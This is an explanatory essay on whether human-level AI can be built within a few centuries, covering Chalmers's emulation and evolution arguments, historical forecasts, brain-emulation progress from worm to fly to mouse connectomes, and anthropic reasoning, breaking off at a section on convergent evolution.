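# The case that human-level AI is an engineering problem solvable within a few centuries

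## What does it mean to say human-level AI is a few centuries away?

Human-level AI is a machine at least as capable as an average person across the range of intellectual tasks, judged by what it does. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and for about as long they have disagreed over whether and when it can be built. A number of philosophers, economists and engineers make the few-centuries claim, that human-level AI is possible and that research, if it continues, will produce it within a few hundred years.

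An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow to get from an input to a result. A neural network is a program loosely modeled on the wiring of a brain, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Training means repeatedly adjusting those strengths, usually over many examples, until the network does what its builders want.

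The few-centuries claim has three steps:

1. Human-level AI is possible.
2. Ordinary research and engineering can reach it, without a miracle.
3. The remaining distance is a matter of centuries at most.

The field of AI began with the conjecture that human-level AI is possible. In August 1955, the computer scientist John McCarthy led a proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal, quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024), assumed that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The few-centuries claim requires less, because an engineer might copy a brain or train a network without ever having such a description.

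Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, distinguished between whether human-level AI is possible and whether people could achieve it. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, printed in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), he wrote that the difference between brains and machines is "largely a quantitative matter". But he thought a machine would probably need immensely more storage than anyone had, "possibly more than we shall ever have", and that even with enough storage people might never find the right program.

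### What counts as human level

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) counts a machine as human-level AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human. He uses the term AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Both definitions require comparing the intelligence of very different systems. Chalmers grants that someone might question whether this is possible, but he assumes a common measure to keep the argument simple.

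Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean human-level AI. In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) objects that people are not general intelligences, if a general intelligence is one that can learn whatever any other agent can learn. He uses an example from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one of these bundles in an infant and inserted a device that shuffled its signals into a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive every signal, yet LeCun is sure that it would never learn to see as well through that eye. Yampolskiy's objection to the word "general" is fair, but people commonly use the two terms as synonyms, and the few-centuries claim requires only a machine that matches people, even if it shares their limitations.

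Forecasters often prefer a third term, "high-level machine intelligence". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it, for a survey of experts, as a system that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, proposed a more precise definition. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, with six months of training or less and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggests that someone interested in the job market might instead ask for 70% of occupations at human cost. Changing these numbers changes the forecast date, but few forecasters say which version they mean. A list of occupations also includes manual work, which a definition based on intellectual tasks leaves out. Muehlhauser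 adds that by the time a machine matches people in the last of these occupations, it will probably be far ahead of them in many others, so "human-level" describes only the work it does worst.

All these definitions are based on performance. Chalmers explicitly defines intelligence, for his argument, in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his definition lets him avoid settling the dispute, because a machine with the right outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

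Turing (1950) had made much the same move with his imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness but doubted that anyone had to solve it first. His biographer Andrew Hodges remarks in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test* (2008) that the game gave some definiteness to the idea of being as intelligent as a person. In 1956, McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon objected that a machine with a stored reply to everything a judge could type would win by looking up its replies, which hardly anyone would call thinking. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answers that Turing was offering a criterion for the actual world, where no computer could hold such a table or search it in reasonable time, rather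 than a definition for every imaginable world. Such a criterion is enough for a claim about what engineers will build.

### Three rival positions

The claim that human-level AI is a few centuries away does not require the AI to run on a classical computer. Chalmers reviews the best-known arguments that human-level AI is impossible. The philosopher J.R. Lucas reasoned from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can ever emulate human thought. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus's and Penrose's arguments do not rule out human-level AI. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus allows that it may be a mechanical system working below the level of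 symbols and rules. If so, an engineer could in principle build a device that uses the same processes, though it might not be a classical computer.

Others accept that human-level AI is possible but doubt that current science can achieve it. Chalmers's critic Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Another critic, Igor Aleksander, suggested that designers would need a complete psychology of human intelligence before they could surpass it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers Plotnitsky with a very rough estimate, which he admits is unscientific, of a century each for simulating the brain's cells, the rest of its relevant structure, and its body and surroundings. He replies to Aleksander that machine learning and artificial evolution may take routes quite unlike that of human intelligence, and so not require a complete psychology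 of it.

The remaining rivals expect human-level AI in years or decades. For IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the inventor Ray Kurzweil named 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it could be 20 to 50 years before machines read and reason as fluently as people, and Bostrom found "a small number of decades" credible, with great uncertainty on both sides. All three assume that human-level AI is possible and that research will achieve it. Whether they disagree with the few-centuries claim about timing depends on what "within a few centuries" means.

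### A latest date and a likely date

A forecast that human-level AI is a few centuries away can be an upper bound, meaning the latest date by which it should arrive, or a central estimate, meaning the date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived. Much of the confusion about long AI forecasts comes from mistaking one for the other.

Chalmers's premise is that there will be AI "before long", which he defines as "within centuries". He calls this conservative, and it does leave a margin beyond his own estimate. He says he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades (by 2040), but he puts the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, so his even-odds date was less than ninety years away when he wrote. He uses "soon after", meaning within decades, for the later steps of his argument, from human-level machines to far more capable ones.

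When the economist Robin Hanson and the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered the same IEEE Spectrum question as Kurzweil, they gave central estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. Hanson expected it to take two to four centuries if nobody manages to copy a brain in software. Brooks, who added consciousness to the question, expected machines as intelligent and as conscious as people to take well over a hundred years, perhaps many hundred.

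One person can consistently give both an early and a late date for human-level AI, if the dates go with different probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. In the results Muehlhauser reproduces, the median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The averages were 2034, 2072 and 2168, because some very late answers pulled them upward. A journalist could have used this survey, published in 2014, to report either that experts expect human-level AI in a few decades or that they allow a century and a half for it.

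If someone builds an undisputed human-level AI in 2035, Hanson's and Brooks's estimates will have been badly wrong, but Chalmers's upper bound will have been correct. Similarly, fast progress that falls short of human level is evidence against a central estimate of several centuries, but not against an upper bound of several centuries. Slow progress is only weak evidence against the upper bound. When Aleksander objected that existing AI was a long way from human level, Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on "years" and perhaps on "decades", but did little against "centuries". To overturn the upper bound, a critic would need either an argument that human-level AI is impossible or out of reach, or several hundred years of steady research without success. The upper bound is therefore safe to assert, but someone deciding what to do in the next twenty years learns very little from it.

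### Defeaters

The full premise is that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that the outcome would be bad and stop the research. The definition assumes that anyone who can do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it, so defeaters involve either motives or circumstances.

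The definition of a defeater is deliberately narrow, because if anything that kept human-level AI from arriving counted as one, the claim would be trivially true. A proof that no physical device could match human performance would therefore not be a defeater. It would make the claim false by showing that people never had the capacity to build human-level AI. Chalmers concedes that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity blurs in places, and gives a shortage of resources as a case that could fall on either side. Of the disruptions that Muehlhauser lists as possible complications for AI forecasts, societal collapse and unwillingness to proceed are plainly defeaters, but the exhaustion of easy discoveries looks more like a sign that human-level AI was always further away than people thought.

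Müller and Bostrom similarly told their survey respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Such forecasts are about what research will achieve if it continues. How likely it is to continue is a separate question, and Chalmers does not think considerations from inside AI can settle it.

### Long dates since 1950

The most famous early forecast is shorter, and more modest, than its reputation. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Five minutes of conversation and three wrong verdicts in ten fall a long way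 short of human-level AI. (In 2025, according to HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*, researchers at UC San Diego reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test, a quarter of a century after the date Turing gave.)

Turing was far more cautious about a harder test. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a discussion the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January that year, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in the mathematician Max Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses this remark to dismiss as a myth the idea that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. That seems too strong. Turing could consistently hold both views, because the prediction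 for 2000 was about a brief chat with an average judge and the 100-year one was about unrestricted questioning. "At least" also makes 2052 the earliest date for the harder test, so an earlier success would prove him wrong, but he gave no likely or latest date.

Shorter forecasts dominated the next two decades. In a companion study of past predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the statistician I.J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The profession as a whole was less sure. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more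 than 50.

McCarthy gave the widest range. The earliest printed version Muehlhauser found is in a 1977 article, where McCarthy says the field needs conceptual breakthroughs, puts the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and concludes, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years." He gave the same range for domestic robots in a 1978 article, and in 1981 Minsky quoted him as having said "four to 400 years". McCarthy had earlier been more optimistic. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Muehlhauser could not tell how likely McCarthy thought different dates within the later range were. McCarthy may have had no way to tell either, since he thought the date depended on conceptual breakthroughs.

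## Would copying a human brain in software produce human-level AI?

A brain emulation is a simulation of a brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Engineers who emulated an ordinary human brain would have a machine about as capable as an ordinary human, even if they had no idea why it worked. Chalmers builds his main argument for human-level AI on this possibility:

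1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees nothing in biology or physics that makes the brain an exception.

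He has two reasons for thinking that people will be able to emulate it. First, computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, so in principle they can emulate any machine by simulating all of its matter. Second, scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. Only the second reason bears on when emulation will happen, because the first shows at most that it is possible. Simulating a brain particle by particle would need computers far more powerful than any in prospect, so "before long" depends on a much coarser simulation being good enough.

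An emulation of a human brain would be human-level AI almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces patterns of behaviour. It reproduces them only approximately. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences in their state can grow into large ones, and no emulation could predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, ask only that the copy behave as the original might have behaved under the same noise. This looser standard does not weaken the argument, because someone whose neurons had fired slightly differently this morning would be no less intelligent.

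Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Lucas denies that the brain is a machine, Penrose and Dreyfus deny that a computer could emulate it, and Searle and Block deny that the emulation would necessarily have a mind. Other critics worry that software would lack a body and a culture. Chalmers replies that engineers could emulate the body and its surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more computing power.

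### The dualist objection

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection may be Cartesian dualism, the view that some aspects of the mind, such as consciousness, are not physical but substantially affect what the brain does. If so, a perfect simulation of the brain's physical parts would leave out something that affects behaviour, and the simulated person might behave less intelligently than the original, or hardly behave at all.

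Many dualists can accept the emulation argument. If consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on behaviour, an emulation would act the same way without it. Chalmers himself is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. To block the conclusion, a dualist must hold both that non-physical processes affect behaviour and that nobody can emulate or create those processes. The second claim is needed because, if a non-physical influence followed regular laws, researchers could in principle discover those laws and add them to the simulation, as they would for any other force.

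Chalmers sees little evidence that anything non-physical influences the brain, and little reason to think that the causal role of consciousness, if it has one, would be impossible to emulate. He does not consider the question entirely settled while people know so little about the brain and consciousness. Emulation might help settle it, because a Cartesian dualist should expect a complete and accurate emulation to fail in ways that no missing physical detail explains. Nobody has yet built an emulation complete enough for this test, even of a worm.

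### A route that needs no theory of intelligence

Most arguments about when human-level AI will arrive stall because nobody knows how far away it is. Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought brain emulation was different because it has a well-defined goal and might be reachable by extending existing technology. Their central hypothesis is that an engineer does not need to understand the brain as a whole, only to have a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Under this hypothesis, the engineer could copy how a piece of cortex is organised without knowing why it is organised that way.

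They acknowledge that researchers need some theory to recognise which data matter, and enough knowledge of normal brain activity to tell whether a simulation is working. But this is much less than a theory of how people reason. It is knowledge about neurons (nerve cells) and synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), which neuroscientists already know how to study.

Chalmers uses emulation to set a latest date for human-level AI, and he does not predict that it will be the first method to succeed. Machine learning or some other method might work earlier, but emulation would still be available if every other method failed.

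The copy can also be less exact than popular accounts of "uploading" suggest. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several levels of success. A functional emulation produces basic brain activity, such as a waking state. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do. An individual emulation keeps the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned. The few-centuries claim requires only a species-generic emulation, although one with no one's memories would presumably have to be educated before it could do a job. The claim does not depend on whether a copy would be the same person as the original.

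### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

To scan a brain, technicians fix it with chemicals to preserve its structure, slice it, and photograph each slice under a microscope. The process destroys the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, on which the roadmap draws, agreed that the images would need to resolve blocks of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which only electron microscopes could do at the time.

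Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software must align the slices, trace every neuron from one slice to the next, find the synapses, recognise each cell's type, and estimate how strongly each part responds to its inputs. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. Sandberg and Bostrom named estimating these responses as one of the main uncertainties in the plan, because electron microscopes show shapes well but chemistry poorly.

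Simulation means running the brain model on a computer, connected to a simulated body and environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain itself would take.

### How much detail is enough?

The resources needed for all three steps depend on how finely the model must represent the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. They assume that the brain has scale separation, meaning that large-scale events do not depend on the details at a much smaller scale. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by copying its logic and ignoring its electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, however, nobody can predict the large movements without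 simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked scale separation.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most experts expected a brain emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each part of the cell. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought early emulations might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes.

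For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the storage and computing power needed to copy a human brain in software. They then worked out when a million dollars would buy that computing power if hardware kept improving at its historical rate. They used two trends because computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

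| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year on supercomputer trend | Year on ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
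| Protein complexes | Also proteins and their states | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| Single molecules | Each molecule's position and motion | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if a model of the brain's electrophysiology is detailed enough. If hardware follows the slower trend, only a project with a billion dollars to spend on hardware could do it by then, in 2049 instead of 2068.

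A simpler calculation counts only the signals that pass through synapses. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Suppose each of them handles between one and ten signals a second:

- low end: 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 signal per second = 10¹⁴ events per second
- high end: 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 signals per second = 10¹⁶ events per second

Rates this low are plausible because firing uses energy. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of progress since the roadmap, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) calculated from a fruit fly brain's oxygen consumption that its neurons could average at most about four spikes a second. The roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ for a spiking network is a hundred times the top of the range, largely because that kind of simulation updates every connection about a thousand times a second, even when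 no signal is passing.

The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is within the range estimated for emulating a human brain. No emulation followed because nobody had a wiring diagram of a human brain to run on it. Such estimates measure the computing power needed to run a finished model and don't address how to obtain the model.

Published estimates of the computing power needed also vary widely. Those that Sandberg and Bostrom collected run from about 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second, the highest coming from a physicist who treated tiny structures inside each neuron as switches. This range makes a forecast in decades unreliable, but it matters much less for a forecast in centuries. They estimated that each extra factor of ten delays the date by about five years, so sixteen factors of ten add about eighty years. That holds only while hardware keeps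 improving exponentially, and they expected the trend to break at some point.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The obvious animal to test the plan on is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. In 1986 biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, which shows roughly 5,000 chemical synapses. They had spent about fifteen years tracing the neurons by hand on printed micrographs. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately.

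Nobody has yet reproduced the worm's full behaviour. In a companion guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Schons, who led the 2025 survey, expects sceptics to respond that there is "still no convincing digital worm". The most complete model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the neurons in considerable detail, inside a body with 96 muscles. It wriggles towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Real worms also sleep, search for food in stages, and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm.

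Biologists have had a map of a worm's 300 neurons for forty years without producing a working emulation of the worm. This is a serious objection to any claim that human brain emulation is close, because a map of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons may not be enough either. The worm effort has failed so far partly because biologists had the map long before they had the tools to see what the neurons were doing. They could not switch worm neurons on and off with light until 2005, and they can still record only about half of the neurons at once.

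Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside the synapses. The diagram was correct, but it was not enough to predict what the worm's nervous system does.

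Some researchers have tried to model the brain without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Reaching about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Such a model is also not an emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it, which is a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain. They compare it to a chatbot trained on someone's diary, which may write just like the diarist but will probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out.

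### From the fly to the mouse

The emulation programme has had its best results with fruit flies. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, whose members correct the output of neuron-tracing software, published the wiring diagram of an adult female fly's brain in *Nature*. The diagram contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Imaging the brain took 21 million pictures, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

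In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to a release by the British research funder UKRI, reprinted in WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain models built on the female map correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming. This is evidence for scale separation, at least in flies, because crude model neurons with the right connections reproduced some of what the living circuits do.

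In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of all 139,255 neurons in a fly's brain to a simulated body (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae.

The demonstration is impressive but easy to overrate. The female map leaves out the nerve cord, which connects the brain to the legs, so something other than mapped wiring must have turned the brain's output into steps. The male map includes the cord and should allow a more demanding test. The model's connections also never change, so the simulated fly cannot form memories. Real flies remember being rejected by a mate and how past fights ended. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a model that cannot learn falls short of a species-generic emulation,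 which the argument for human-level AI requires.

Maps of mammal brains still cover only fragments. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's whole brain, but 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the FlyWire map. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

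Computing power is now a smaller obstacle to brain emulation than experimental data, which the summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies as the bottleneck, ahead of both hardware and algorithms. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and the funding for large scanning facilities to be the likeliest obstacles. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single advanced chip can perform, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but with simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring.

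### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but a simulation also needs data on how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how readily each neuron fires. These properties depend on molecules that an electron microscope barely shows, including the receptors at the synapse and the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Connectomes also often miss gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells.

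Besides synapses, brains have chemicals that change the behaviour of whole circuits, as hormones do in the body. The worm makes more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that no simulation of the worm includes them.

A static map also leaves out the rules by which the brain learns. It records the connections at the moment of death, but not how experience would have strengthened, weakened or replaced them. This may be the most serious gap for human-level AI, because a person who could learn nothing new would soon fail at most jobs.

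Modellers can fill some of these gaps by inference. FlyWire's researchers used software to infer the main signalling chemical of most of the fly's neurons. Expansion microscopy, a newer technique, swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, while coloured labels mark particular proteins. But Zanichelli and colleagues judge that working out what a neuron does from its structure alone is still an unsolved problem.

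The alternative would be to record the neurons in a living brain. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. The most recorded in a mouse is about a million, roughly 1% of its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole mammalian brains out of reach for the foreseeable future. Dead tissue doesn't have these limits, because a laboratory can scan it for as long as necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to measure everything in worms, fish and flies, learn from those animals how structure determines function, and apply the result to maps of larger brains.

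### Is "within centuries" reasonable?

The summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. Researchers who work on emulation have an incentive to be optimistic about it, and earlier researchers were also optimistic. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later put roughly a billion euros into the related Human Brain Project, but several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder than expected.

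Not all newer projects aim at emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and noted doubts about whether it would be feasible or useful. A model trained to match recordings might reproduce a brain's activity without reproducing what causes that activity.

Mapping costs give a rough check on the longer timescale. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. That matches the low end of a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, quoted by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, of $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading a mouse brain. The estimate for imaging was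 another $200 million to $300 million. Mapping a human brain would cost about $10 trillion, which no one will pay.

But the price has fallen by a factor of 165 in about forty years. If it fell as far again in the next forty, a neuron would cost about 60 cents and a human brain about $60 billion, which a large government could afford. Two prices from different animals are weak evidence of a trend, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI has already brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so more money and people could speed it up considerably.

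Even if progress were several times slower than this, the map would be affordable within a couple of centuries, and the computing would probably be available sooner. Chalmers's "within centuries" is therefore a reasonable bet as far as scanning and computing go. The case is weaker on interpretation. If the rules learned in flies and fish do not carry over to human neurons, researchers will need another way to find out what each neuron in the map does, and cheaper scanning will not provide one.

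## What does the evolution of human intelligence show about how hard it is to build?

Copying a brain is only one route to human-level AI. Chalmers has another argument, which starts from the fact that human intelligence already exists and that no engineer designed it:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
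3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Natural selection has no foresight. Animals differ slightly from their parents, and over many generations the traits that help them leave more offspring become common. An engineer can choose a goal, test an idea before building it, and abandon a design that leads nowhere. Chalmers reasons that people should therefore be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did.

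Moravec made a similar argument in 1976, according to Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before engineers achieved it. One weakness of the comparison is that flight evolved separately in each of those groups, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows.

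### Why "mechanically and nonmiraculously"

Someone could accept that evolution produced human intelligence and still deny that people can do the same. They might think that a superintelligent being or some nonmechanical process helped, that evolution was extremely lucky, or that it depended on a history too complex to duplicate. Chalmers deals with most of these objections by changing the first premise to "Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously" and the "if" clause of the second premise to match.

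The new wording makes the second premise much harder to deny, though it adds no evidence. If an ordinary physical process produced intelligence without help or extraordinary luck, it would be strange if people could never do the same. Anyone who thinks evolution needed divine guidance or extraordinary luck now has to reject the first premise instead. Biologists have plenty of evidence against divine guidance, but luck is much harder to rule out because nobody has seen evolution run twice.

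The objection about history still applies to the second premise. Evolution might have worked mechanically and without much luck, but through a sequence of climates, predators and rivals that no laboratory could recreate. Engineers could ignore that history only if there were another way to build an intelligent machine. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and he acknowledges that artificial evolution, like every other method in AI, had led to optimistic predictions followed by disappointment.

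### Every observer's planet produced intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom examine the objection from luck in detail. They compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, there is a smooth path of small improvements from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds. (The universe would have to be far larger than the part astronomers can see for this to happen even once.)

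People would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether it was easy or hard to evolve, because planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to notice. This is called an observation selection effect. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners learns nothing about the odds by asking whether they won. So the fact that humans evolved, which is all the original first premise asserts, may be no evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

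Showing that human intelligence evolved easily would not be enough either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument also needs some reason to think engineers can solve problems that evolution solved, and that reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of engineering. Someone who expects engineers to solve even problems that evolution could solve only by a fluke would not need the evolutionary argument.

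### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

How much the selection effect matters depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a puzzle. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows this setup then learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

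Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only 1% are. So the probability of heads is:

- 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%

Under the self-indication assumption, people should also take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before looking at the room number, they should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The low room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

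The two rules give very different answers about evolution. If people reason as a random sample of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that they evolved doesn't favour either hypothesis, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Adding the self-indication assumption makes Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as before relative to Hard Intelligence, because there would be that many more observers if it were true. Even if all the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

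That conclusion is suspiciously strong for one reached without looking at any biology. The same assumption implies that there are certainly infinitely many observers like us, as long as that had any chance of being true to begin with. Some philosophers accept this consequence, but for everyone else, the case has to rest on evidence that the selection effect does not explain away.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

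The selection effect guarantees that people will find every step needed for human intelligence in their own ancestry, but not that they will find similar abilities in other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which unrelated groups develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

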